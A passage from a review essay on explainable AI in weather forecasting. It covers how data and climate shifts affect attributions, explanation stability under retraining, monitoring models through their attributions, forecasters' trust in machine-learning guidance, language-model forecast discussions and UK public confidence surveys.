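Most models are trained on a reanalysis but start their live forecasts from a centre's current analysis. ECMWF had to retrain the AIFS for its analysis upgrade of May 2026. Seasonal models have few observed years to learn from, so researchers often train them on climate simulations and apply them to observations. A network may also run in a region missing from its training data, as Clare and colleagues' network did in the Atlantic. When a centre retrains a model on newer data, the model changes along with the data.

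The climate is changing too. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured how far ERA5 has moved since 1979. They described each month by its temperature, its rainfall, the total moisture in the air and the pressure pattern about 5 km up. Then they split the years 1979 to 2025 into five periods and compared each later period with the first, using the energy distance between two sets of months X and Y:

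ED = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here E is an average over randomly drawn months, and X′ is another month from the same period as X. The first term is the average difference between months from different periods, and the remaining terms subtract the average difference within each period. The result is zero if the two periods have the same distribution. The evidence that the distributions differ grew steadily with the gap between the periods.

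### When an attribution should change

A shift can alter the inputs, such as how dry the soil usually is. It can also alter the link between inputs and outcome, such as how much dry soil heats the air. A small linear model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose it forecasts a June maximum in °C as

f = 22 + 2p + 3s

where p is the strength of the high pressure and s the dryness of the soil, both zero in an average June of the training years. With that average June as the reference state, each input's attribution is its weight times its value.

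Suppose the climate dries until the average June has s = 1. The soil's average attribution correctly rises from 0 to 3 °C, because dry soil now adds 3 °C to a typical forecast. The model and its gradient, (2, 3), have not changed. If the weather service updates its reference state to the new average June, the soil's average attribution returns to zero. Two services running the same model on the same days could therefore disagree about whether its explanations had changed if only one had updated its reference state.

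Now suppose the soil is as dry as before, but forest has replaced farmland. Tree roots reach deeper water, so each unit of surface dryness adds only 1 °C. The old model still attributes 3 °C to each unit. The explanation is stable and faithful to the model, but the forecast is 2 °C too hot for every unit of dryness.

| What changes | What a sound attribution does |
|---|---|
| Soils become drier | The soil's share grows |
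| Dry soil heats the air less, and the centre keeps the old model | Stays the same, while the forecasts go wrong |
| Dry soil heats the air less, and the centre retrains the model | The soil's share shrinks |
| A data supplier switches from Celsius to kelvin | Stays the same |
| The centre retrains the model on almost the same data | Hardly changes |

A change in a forecast's attributions is a fault only if nothing relevant has changed, as when the data are converted to new units or the model is routinely retrained. Otherwise, the change may be correct.

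Attributions can change even when the distribution of forecasts does not. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data and x₂ between 1 and 2, and the two ranges are swapped in the new data. The forecasts have the same distribution in both, but the average attributions move from (0, 0) to (+1, −1). A weather equivalent would be a model that forecasts equally hot summers in both periods, but attributes the heat to soil conditions in the first and to pressure in the second.

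### Explanations that go out of date

Some explanation methods summarise the model with a simpler one, and the summary can fail on new data even if the model has not changed. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes how this happens. Suppose two weather stations have always recorded the same temperature, and a model issues warnings from station B alone. An explanation that wrongly attributes the warnings to station A still predicts every one correctly. If someone moves station A to a hilltop, the explanation starts to fail, and its error can be detected for the first time.

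One study built explanations of a neural network using data from one place and tested them on data from another. Its three datasets covered bail, school graduation and diabetes, each in two places, such as two states. It measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same answer as the model. The explanation methods were SHAP, LIME (which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case) and MUSE (which writes a set of if–then rules). On the bail data, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.64 and SHAP's from 0.76 to 0.66. Across all three datasets and methods, fidelity fell by 12 to 23%.

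Their own method chooses the summary that does best under the worst of many small shifts, and its fidelity fell by at most about 7%. But fidelity can be stable and still poor. In its simplest form, the method had a fidelity of 0.57 on the school data in both places.

The LIME and SHAP summaries in this test each combined a few local explanations to describe the whole model. Unlike these summaries, a gradient or Integrated Gradients map is computed anew from the network for each forecast, so only the reference state can go out of date.

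Explanations of a network's internal activity, however, can become less accurate when the data shift. Some, like Cheon's for the Sonny-ENS ensemble, describe that activity as a mixture of directions learned by a second network. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shift in the data can turn the activity away from those directions. Suppose all the activity in training lay along (1, 0), and the explanation learned only that direction. If the activity in new data lies along (0.8, 0.6), the explanation captures 0.8² = 64% of its squared length. Lim and colleagues correct this by rotating the learned directions to fit the new activity, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They tested the correction on language models, so their results don't show how large the problem is in a weather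 model.

### What survives retraining

Weather centres retrain their models regularly, and forecasters would like the explanations to carry over. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, tested this on World Health Organization data. They trained two networks to predict from 18 health and economic figures whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. One was trained on the data from before 2012 and the other on all the data, both from the same random start. They counted the test cases in which the most important inputs were the same and had the same sign in both networks.

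| Explanation method | Same top three inputs | Same top five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 18% | 3% |
| SHAP | 13% | 5% |
| LIME | 27% | 6% |
| SmoothGrad | 91% | 90% |

The shift was mild because the second dataset contained all of the first. Most of the changes in the top inputs therefore look like faults, although some probably arose because related health figures can substitute for each other.

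SmoothGrad's averaging works well when the input is 18 separate numbers, but it blurs weather maps, so a weather service shouldn't expect 90% agreement when using it on maps.

Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit on how far retraining can move a network's parameters θ:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √( L × d / γ ) + C

Here d is the distance between the old and new datasets, and L measures how steeply the first network responds to its inputs. γ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, and C is a small constant. The gradients can change only in proportion to the change in the parameters. A developer can choose γ but can't control d.

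In the life-expectancy test, a weight decay of 0.001 cut the average change in the gradient from 0.295 to 0.150, and 0.01 cut it to 0.003. Part of this reduction may not mean the explanations are more stable, because weight decay also tends to shrink the gradients. Continuing to train the old network instead of retraining from scratch more than halved the change in the parameters, but reduced the change in the gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122.

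### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a general score for stability in February 2026. Let E(x) be the explanation for input x, and let Δ be the average distance between E(x) and the explanation after a small change that should not matter. The Explanation Reliability Index is

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The index equals 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as the changes grow. It has five versions, for random noise in the input, inputs that duplicate one another, successive time steps, updates to the model, and a shift in the data.

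One of the tests used a recurrent network that forecasts hourly electricity demand in five zones of Norway. The researchers published the values of Δ, which convert to the following scores:

| Explanation method | Noise | Duplicate inputs | Next time step | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Permuting inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
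| Random numbers | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The standard methods score poorly on all the tests, which fits the results on retraining. But random numbers score higher than any standard method on the last two tests, so a high score is not evidence that an explanation contains information. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which other robustness tests share. Their preferred method scores a perfect 1 on all four tests by construction. On another dataset, one published value of Δ is negative, although a distance cannot be negative.

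The reliability scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. The researchers used the inputs each method ranked highest to forecast Norwegian demand with a linear model. The inputs chosen by Integrated Gradients explained 72% of the variation and those chosen by permutation explained 33%, even though the two methods have nearly the same reliability scores in the table.

For data shift, Δ is the distance between the average explanation on the old data and on the new. The main experiments computed the other four scores but not the one for data shift. In the example with the swapped ranges, the average attribution moved from (0, 0) to (+1, −1), a distance of √2, so the index is 1/(1 + 1.41) = 0.41. The score is low even though the model had not changed and the attributions correctly reflected the change in its inputs. The attributions also satisfy the condition that Sengupta and colleagues set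 for a robust explanation, which lets the average explanation move in proportion to the shift. A service could treat a low score as a fault only after establishing that the weather driving its forecasts had stayed the same.

### Equal accuracy, different temperatures

Data shift can also expose differences between models that seemed interchangeable. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from chemical sensors. Each used humidity plus sensors that the other did not. Žliobaitė trained them on an early stretch of the record and tested them on a later one, after a gap in which the sensors' behaviour had changed.

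The models did about equally well on the usual tests of error on the later data, uncertainty calibration and robustness to noise. Yet their estimates differed systematically, by an amount that depended on the true temperature. A laboratory would look for a fault if two thermometers disagreed in this way, but comparing the models' average errors would not reveal the disagreement.

The models' explanations had to differ because the models used different sensors. But the models were equally good, so neither explanation can be taken to show how temperature relates to the sensors. Žliobaitė concludes that post hoc explanations are meaningful only to the extent that the underlying quantity is stable across acceptable models. This limits what explanations can show about the weather, though a map can still describe its own model correctly. The evidence comes from one pair of simple models on one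 dataset, but the check is easy to repeat elsewhere. A forecasting service could train a second model on different inputs and plot the disagreement against temperature, paying particular attention to high temperatures.

### A warmer climate

None of these tests involved a change of climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues studied such a change using emulators, which are networks that replace part of a climate model, in this case the clouds, rain and radiation too small for its grid. They trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Because some seasons are harder to predict than others, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season.

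The ratio generally rose with the energy distance between the two seasons, in every region and for every type of network. A physical formula for radiation with only 38 adjustable parameters held up better than any network, but was much less accurate in the season it was fitted to. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies fell between the formula and the other networks.

The researchers trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall and tested whether seasons can stand in for climate change. In three of four regions, the designs that performed best under a change of season also performed best when trained on data from 1979 to 1988 and tested on data from 2019 to 2025. Developers can therefore use a change of season to test designs without waiting for the climate to change.

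Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested accuracy, not explanations, but their results also affect how useful an explanation is. A network whose errors grow this quickly has learned responses that hold only near its training data, so a faithful explanation of a forecast outside that range will describe responses that no longer hold.

Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, used machine learning to estimate the chance that a Californian wildfire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. "Attribution" here means estimating how much climate change has raised the risk of an event. The average calibration error rose from 0.0008 on the coolest days to 0.029 on the hottest. Some of that rise may occur because large fires are more common in hot weather, which leaves more room for error. Even so, the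 probabilities were least reliable in the conditions that climate change is making more frequent.

Chou and colleagues also reran their models with each day's weather changed to what it might have been before industrialisation, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for testing an explanation. On 67% of the days with extreme fire growth, six models with nearly equal skill disagreed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. On a typical day of this kind, the largest estimate was 4.7 times the smallest. Averaged over all the days, the estimates agreed on the direction and differed by a factor of only 1.18. Rerunning a model with changed inputs shows how that model responds, but for a single extreme day, another equally good model may well respond in the opposite direction.

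### Heatwave precursors over six decades

Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *XAI4Extremes*, compared explanations across periods. They trained a network to use 23 weather variables from the preceding seven days to predict whether a dry-season heatwave was about to begin in Indochina. The ERA5 data covered 1959 to 2022 and contained 120 heatwaves and 600 other cases. They removed the warming trend before defining heatwaves so that the events would be spread fairly evenly over the years. They explained the correctly predicted heatwaves with Integrated Gradients and averaged the resulting maps within each of five periods.

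The temperature 11 to 12 km up was more important in the later periods than in the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that warmer air at that height suppresses cloud and lets more sunshine reach the ground, and they see the shift as a possible fingerprint of climate change.

The network was the same in all five periods, so the trend cannot come from changes in its weights. The high-altitude air before heatwaves warmed, and in the linear model that alone would raise the attribution. The maps therefore can't show that this air now has a stronger effect on heatwaves. They do show that the trend doesn't simply reflect general warming, because temperatures near the ground also rose strongly while their attribution did not.

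The trend is also based on few events. The network caught between 35 and 67% of the heatwaves in each period, so each map is based on 9 to 16 heatwaves. The maps leave out the heatwaves it missed, which may have had other causes. The last period was also the test data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a changing climate from the effect of using cases the network had not trained on.

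Researchers could separate the two explanations of the trend by training one network on the early decades and another on the late ones, then explaining the same heatwaves with both. If the maps differed by more than they do between training runs, the link itself might have changed.

### Inputs that keep their meaning

Developers can also reduce the shift before training. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewriting the inputs so that they have nearly the same distribution in a cold climate and a warm one.

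Humidity is the simplest case. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so if it can hold 20 grams per kilogram in the training climate, it can hold about 34 in a climate 8 °C warmer. A network might learn to expect heavy rain at 17 grams per kilogram. That rule works in the training climate, where 17 grams is a relative humidity of 85%, but fails in the warmer one, where it is only 50%. If the network receives relative humidity instead, it can learn a rule that works in both climates.

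Beucler and colleagues tested this on a network that estimates how small-scale clouds, rain and radiation heat and moisten the air. They trained it on simulations of a planet covered by ocean, with the sea 4 °C colder than today, and tested it with the sea 4 °C warmer than today. In the warm tropics, the ordinary network's error rose about tenfold. Switching to relative humidity cut it by a factor of 5 to 10. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface. With all three changes, the error was within about 25% of that of a network trained in the warm climate.

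Rewriting the inputs also changed the explanations. The researchers used SHAP to measure how the inputs at each height affected the heating at every other height. In the ordinary network, temperature and humidity at almost any height affected the heating everywhere. Some of that is physical, since warm air rises from the surface. But moisture high up also seemed to affect the air below, which looks more like a side effect of inputs that vary together. With the rewritten inputs, the heating at each height depended mainly on conditions near that height. The explanations also differed much less between networks trained in the cold climate and those trained in the warm one.

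This is the best evidence here that developers can make explanations more stable without smoothing them, because the forecasts also improved. But the maps look tidy partly because of how the inputs are defined. The buoyancy of the air at 5 km includes the temperature and moisture near the ground, so an effect of surface moisture can appear on the map as an effect at 5 km. A forecaster has to know how the developers built each input to read such a map correctly.

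The method also requires knowing in advance which relationships will still hold as the climate warms. Rescaling evaporation works less well over land, where plants and dry soil limit evaporation and where heat warnings apply.

### Changed attributions as an alarm

A seasonal forecast takes months to check, and a model's record on extreme heat may take years to build up. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, studies the period before outcomes are known, when nobody can calculate a model's accuracy. The ensemble spread may not give a warning during this period either, as Almeida and colleagues found when they withheld satellite data.

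Mougan and colleagues watch the attributions instead:

1. Compute the attributions for past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute them for the new cases, using the same reference state.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell, from its attributions alone, whether a case is old or new.
4. Raise an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than guessing on cases it has not seen.
5. Read the classifier's weights to find which inputs have changed their role.

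Monitoring attributions has advantages over monitoring the inputs or the forecasts alone. If an input that the model ignores drifts, its attribution stays at zero, so there is no false alarm. If the forecasts as a whole shift, the attributions must shift too, because they add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference output. Attributions can also reveal changes that cancel out in the forecasts, as in the example with the swapped ranges.

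The method can also detect a change in how inputs occur together. In one test, the outcome was the product of two inputs, and the new data differed only in the correlation between them, which rose from 0 to 0.2. Standard tests on each input separately found no change, but the same tests on the attributions found a clear difference. In a heatwave model, the equivalent would be high pressure and dry soil coinciding more often without either becoming more common. But the test used 50,000 cases from each period, whereas a single summer has 92 days. Even if those days were independent, a correlation of 0.2 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

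Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. The detector found the smallest change in California in 2018 and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This order is roughly what one would expect, which shows that the method can rank shifts by size. All these tests used tables with a modest number of inputs, and the researchers leave open whether the method works on images, which are closer to weather maps.

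A weather service would also have to compare attributions from similar periods, because they differ between July and January and between El Niño years and other years. Otherwise, it would get false alarms every season. It would have to compare this July with earlier Julys, which leaves few cases.

A change of analysis system would be easier to study first, because a centre can run the old and new systems for the same dates. Any difference in the attributions would then come from the analyses and not the weather. ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026 was one such opportunity. None of these studies tracked an operational forecast model's explanations through such a change, so they don't show whether the attributions would have identified the inputs that caused the trouble.

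An alarm also does not mean that the forecasts have become worse. In the linear model, drier soils would set it off even though every forecast remained correct. If forest spread, the forecasts would be too hot, but the alarm would not go off because neither the inputs nor the model had changed. Mougan and colleagues state that no method of this kind can detect a change in the link between inputs and outcome without outcome data. To detect such a change, the service has to wait for the observed temperatures and check its errors on the days with dry soil.

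## What forecasters do with explanations

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the forecaster on shift. Researchers have asked forecasters whether they like explanations and whether explanations make them trust a model, but have rarely measured whether forecasters make better decisions with them. An explanation can increase trust without improving decisions, because trusting a forecast only helps if the forecast is reliable.

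Suppose a model forecasts, for each of 100 days, whether the temperature will pass a warning threshold, and it is right on 80 of them. A forecaster accepts 70 of the 80 correct forecasts and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, and overrules the rest, making 70 + 15 = 85 correct decisions. With explanation maps, the forecaster accepts 76 of the correct forecasts and 14 of the wrong ones. They trust the model more, accepting 90 forecasts instead of 75, but make only 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, so the maps would look like a success in a survey that measured only trust.

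### How forecasters judge a new product

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service (NWS), each from a different office, between October 2021 and May 2022. Each forecaster spent about an hour and a half on one of two AI prototypes, both new to them. One gave the probability of large hail, using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The other used a convolutional network to estimate whether a storm would be a supercell (a long-lived rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. Forecasters care about the type because each brings different hazards.

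Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 attributes of guidance, their word for any model output or tool they consult. They rated each attribute once for learning a new product and once for using it on shift. At least half of them called seven attributes essential in both situations:

- comparing the guidance with observations
- knowing how it fails
- knowing how well it verifies
- knowing how well it verifies against other guidance
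- interacting with it
- seeing the inputs behind a particular output
- knowing which input variables it uses

Another six passed that mark in only one of the two situations. Knowing which information was most important to the model's output, such as through input rankings or attribution heat maps, was one of the 20 attributes but isn't among the 13 that passed. With 16 people, a few different answers could change the list, but these forecasters evidently cared more about when a product fails than about a map of what drove its output.

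In the interview, each forecaster read a short introduction and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read six more pieces of information while thinking aloud, and sorted each one by its effect on their trust.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data and procedure | 11 | 2 | 1 |
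| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Results when fed by a different weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

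Nearly everything the forecasters read raised their trust, including the names of the developers' institutions. Cains and colleagues didn't include a poor product, so the ratings can't show whether forecasters would have rated one lower. Several forecasters trusted the storm-type product because its storms developed as they expected. People also judge explanation maps by whether they look plausible, and that check has the same weakness.

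### Why trust took time

Forecasters who rated the products highly were not necessarily ready to use them. One raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the hail product before trusting it further. Another said that using a new product once or twice changes nothing and that it takes multiple cases. Forecasters described learning over time which model handles which weather situation, so that they can correct for its tendencies. One wanted training on how the probabilities were derived, but before the storm season rather than on the day of a severe storm.

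Cains and colleagues distinguish three phases, which can overlap, in how forecasters evaluate a new product. Forecasters first check it against what they know about the atmosphere. Then, away from the forecast desk, they study its past cases, inputs and failures. Finally, they watch it in real time alongside observations and other models, and may start to use it. The researchers note that forecasters treat any new tool this way, whether or not it uses machine learning.

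This way of building trust suits thunderstorms, because a forecaster in the central United States may see dozens in a season. Seasonal outlooks and record heat offer far fewer cases, so forecasters have more reason to rely on explanations for them, although explanations were least dependable at long lead times.

### What forecasters think of machine learning

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, which ran until July 2023. The interviewers told 17 of the 29 forecasters at the start that the product used AI or machine learning. They showed the other 12 the same technical details but called the product "new guidance", and told them at the end that it used AI or machine learning. None of the 12 said that this made them think worse of the product, and some became more interested.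 Several said they cared only about how well it verified and whether it helped.

No forecaster interviewed opposed using machine learning, though Wirz and colleagues note that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet. Many worried about losing their jobs or their part in the forecast. Others worried that a model would miss extremes because its training data contain so few. One said they would trust a physics-based model over a machine-learning one for extremes, which was reasonable in 2023. The 2026 results on heat records make that preference less reasonable for heat a few days ahead, but it is still reasonable for the peak winds of tropical cyclones.

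Some forecasters also misunderstood the models. A fairly common belief was that the models keep learning from each forecast, but most stay fixed until their developers retrain them. One forecaster expected them to be free of human bias, although people had labelled the training images for the storm-type product by hand. A forecaster who thinks a model has already learned from last week's mistake may trust it too much this week, and an attribution map wouldn't correct that belief.

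Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) also found few differences between how people judge machine-learning products and how they judge others. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* reports their larger survey of participants in the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, an annual NOAA event where forecasters and researchers try out experimental products.

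People do not always prefer the forecasts that verify best. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a test at the 2024 event in which participants compared seven-day forecasts from three machine-learning models with those from the GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the best-rated machine-learning model, on 4. Their ratings favoured the GFS more often than the objective scores did. The researchers think this is probably because its maps contain more realistic detail. People could well favour a sharp explanation map for the same reason.

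### An explanation interface for rainfall

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, asked forecasters what they wanted before choosing any explanation method. They worked with South Korea's meteorological research institute and held 16 online meetings and three in-person consultations over about a year. Their model uses an hour of radar images to forecast whether each place will have no rain, light rain or heavy rain one to six hours ahead.

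The forecasters wanted to know how the model performs in different rainfall situations, where to look for the first signs of a developing storm, and how reliable a particular forecast is. The interface has a panel for each:

- **Performance.** A second network assigns the current weather to one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, or to no rain. The panel then shows how often the model has caught or missed rain in that type of weather.
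- **Reasoning.** Attribution maps show which parts of the radar image counted towards no rain, light rain and heavy rain.
- **Confidence.** The user can switch between the forecast and the model's probability for it at each grid point.

A further panel shows weather data that the model doesn't use, so that forecasters can check its output against something independent.

To choose an attribution method, the researchers deleted parts of the radar image, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. They adopted Integrated Gradients because its rankings made the forecasts worsen fastest. This is a faithfulness test, and it has the usual drawback that the altered images are unrealistic inputs.

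Outside experts then examined maps for three cases. In one, the attribution matched moist air rising along a mountain range. In another, it was concentrated at the edge of the radar's range, and the researchers considered it an artefact. It probably arose because the storms were moving in from outside that range.

The most useful result for forecasters may be a general limit that they can remember and apply to every forecast without reading an attribution map. Kim and colleagues averaged attributions over 75 cases and found that each forecast point draws on radar data from up to about 150 km away. If storms move at 60 km/h, rain that will arrive in three hours is still 180 km away, outside that range. The researchers suggest that the model's forecasts for three or more hours ahead may be guesses.

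#### Correcting the confidence panel

The model was overconfident, so the researchers rescaled its probabilities. A network like this gives each class k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is normally 1, which gives the leading class a probability of 79% when the scores are 2, 0 and 0. Setting T to 2 lowers that to 58%, but the forecast doesn't change because the same class still leads. Kim and colleagues trained a small network to choose T for each grid point. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 32 percentage points to 0.3 for forecasts six hours ahead, but only from 23 to 17 for forecasts four hours ahead.

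#### What the forecasters said

Four forecasters from the national weather agency compared three versions of the interface. They trusted the versions with explanations more than the one with forecasts alone. But they found the attribution panel hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use either that panel or the confidence panel in practice. They often have to decide quickly, and both panels took effort to read. The attribution method had scored best on the faithfulness test, but that test doesn't measure how easily people can understand the results.

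Kim and colleagues' survey can't support their conclusion that explanations increase "decision utility", because it collected ratings from four people and measured no decisions. It supports the narrower claim that forecasters may trust a system more if it provides explanations, even ones they don't expect to use.

Explanations that show past cases may suit forecasters better, since forecasters already think in terms of similar situations. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) describes an interface that explains a rainfall forecast by showing similar examples, each with the probability that it belongs to a particular rainfall mechanism.

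### Whether explanations improve decisions

Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, ran a controlled experiment with forecasters during the 2022 testbed. On each weekday from 2 May to 3 June, two groups drew maps of the probability of tornadoes, hail and severe wind for the same one-hour periods that afternoon. Each group had two NWS forecasters and four to six other participants. Both groups could use a physics-based thunderstorm ensemble, and one group also had machine-learning probabilities for each storm, with explanation graphics. Participants moved between the groups during the week.

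The group with machine learning made better forecasts of all three hazards on several measures. Its members reported looking at more products than the other group did, and they were not significantly more confident.

The experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed, because the same group received both the probabilities and the graphics. Separating their effects would require a third group that received only the probabilities. Participants had mixed feelings about the graphics, which helped them understand how inputs related to outputs but added to their workload.

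Clicking on a storm brought up a graphic showing where its values for five inputs fell among earlier storms that had produced the hazard, which is not an attribution in the usual sense. The five inputs were the same for every storm and for both models in use. If an unusual sixth input had driven one storm's probability, the graphic would have left it out.

#### Evidence from other work

Experiments in other fields have tested whether people do better when they see an explanation along with a model's prediction. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some saw only the model's assessment, and others also saw a heat map highlighting parts of the image. Both professions did better with the heat map. The benefit may not carry over to forecasting,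 because an inspector can check a highlighted spot for a scratch, but a forecaster who sees northern France highlighted can't tell by looking whether the ground there will heat London.

Other experiments found that explanations also raise trust in wrong answers. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a model that answers questions about pictures. In some cases the researchers gave the model grey versions of the pictures, so it could no longer use colour. Explanations generally made people think the model more competent, however well it was doing, although the researchers had expected them to make the handicap easier to notice. The paper also cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which highlighting the words behind a model's answers made people more likely to accept those answers, whether right or wrong, as in the example of the 100 warning days.

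Confidence scores have a better record on trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 72 people whose trust rose and fell with the model's stated confidence. This helps only if the confidence is calibrated, and Kim and colleagues' model needed correction before it was. The review also cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

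Given this evidence, a warning service has no good reason to expect explanation maps to improve its warnings, and some reason to fear that forecasters who use them will accept more bad forecasts. In a useful trial, researchers would include forecasts they know to be wrong and count how often forecasters accept them with and without an explanation. The result would help a service judge any rule that relies on a human to catch a model's errors.

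### Forecasts put into words

Some developers hope that language models will make forecasts easier to understand by describing them in words. Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *SynopticBench*. They paired 1,367,041 forecast discussions, the texts in which NWS offices describe the expected weather, with maps from the GFS. They asked models that can read images to write a discussion for a given city from a map averaged over the next two days. They trained four of the models further on discussions from 2016 to 2022 and tested all the models on 2024 and 2025.

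The usual scores for generated text measure how much its wording overlaps with a human-written text, so they can miss the errors that matter most. For Columbia, South Carolina, one model described a trough of low pressure over the south-eastern United States, where the forecaster had described a ridge of high pressure. The model's text did not score clearly worse than one that got the pressure right.

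The researchers therefore devised a score called SPACE. It finds each high or low in the two texts and matches those in related places, such as Colorado and the Rockies. Then

SPACE = [1 − |share of lows in the generated text − share of lows in the forecaster's text|] × coverage

The shares count only the matched systems, and coverage is the proportion of all mentioned systems that have a match. In the Columbia case, the model's only matched system was a low and the forecaster's was a high, so the shares were 1 and 0 and the score was 0. If two of four systems match and all are highs, the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

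| Source of the text | SPACE for one location | SPACE for the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained further | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Random past discussion, same office and month | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, with the map | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, without the map | 0.17 | 0.57 |

No model beat an old discussion picked at random from the same office and month nationwide, but all four models with further training did for single locations. Llama scored higher for single locations without the map than with it, which suggests that much of such a low score comes from knowing what forecasters usually write. Higgins and colleagues also scored mentions of fronts and unusual temperatures. Some models beat the random discussions nationwide on these mentions, but so did Llama without the map.

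The models did poorly in these tests, but the results don't settle what language models can do. The models given further training were small, while the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given none, and newer models have come out since. The score also penalizes correct statements that the human forecaster chose to leave out. It checks only one kind of feature at a time, so the Columbia text lost no points for mentioning an inch of snow that the model couldn't have seen on the map. Higgins told the UVA Environmental Institute, in *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026), that a model has to identify the right features and put them in the right place.

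Even a perfect discussion describes only the weather in the forecast, not what led the forecast model to produce it, so it is not an explanation in the sense of an attribution. If a language model writes that London will be hot because the soil in France is dry, it has probably taken that causal claim from the way meteorologists write about heatwaves. The forecast model may not have used the soil at all. A reader could easily miss the difference, because a sentence is much easier to follow than a heat map.

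### What the public thinks

A warning also has to persuade the people it is meant to protect. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI forecasts.

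TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that 11% of respondents were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts and 30% in established ones. It puts overall confidence at 49.4% and 87.7%, respectively, both higher than the Met Office's own figures. The two sources may use different questions or ways of counting, but in each, overall confidence is about 40 points lower for machine-learning forecasts.

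Most of these people had never knowingly used an AI forecast. About a fifth said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls this "rational scepticism" and expects trust to take time to build, much as it did for the NWS forecasters.

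The survey doesn't show how people would respond to an actual warning. After the red heat warning of June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those took action. That forecast didn't come from a machine-learning model alone, but few people are likely to have asked which model produced it. They may have acted because they trusted the Met Office. If so, a machine-learning forecast issued under the same name would start with much of that trust, whether or not that trust was justified.

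## What should be shown before a model feeds an early-warning system

People who receive a heat warning can't check the model behind it, so the weather service has to. It has few official tests to apply. International bodies list the qualities a model should have but have not set pass marks, and European law largely does not regulate weather forecasting.

### What WMO and ITU ask for

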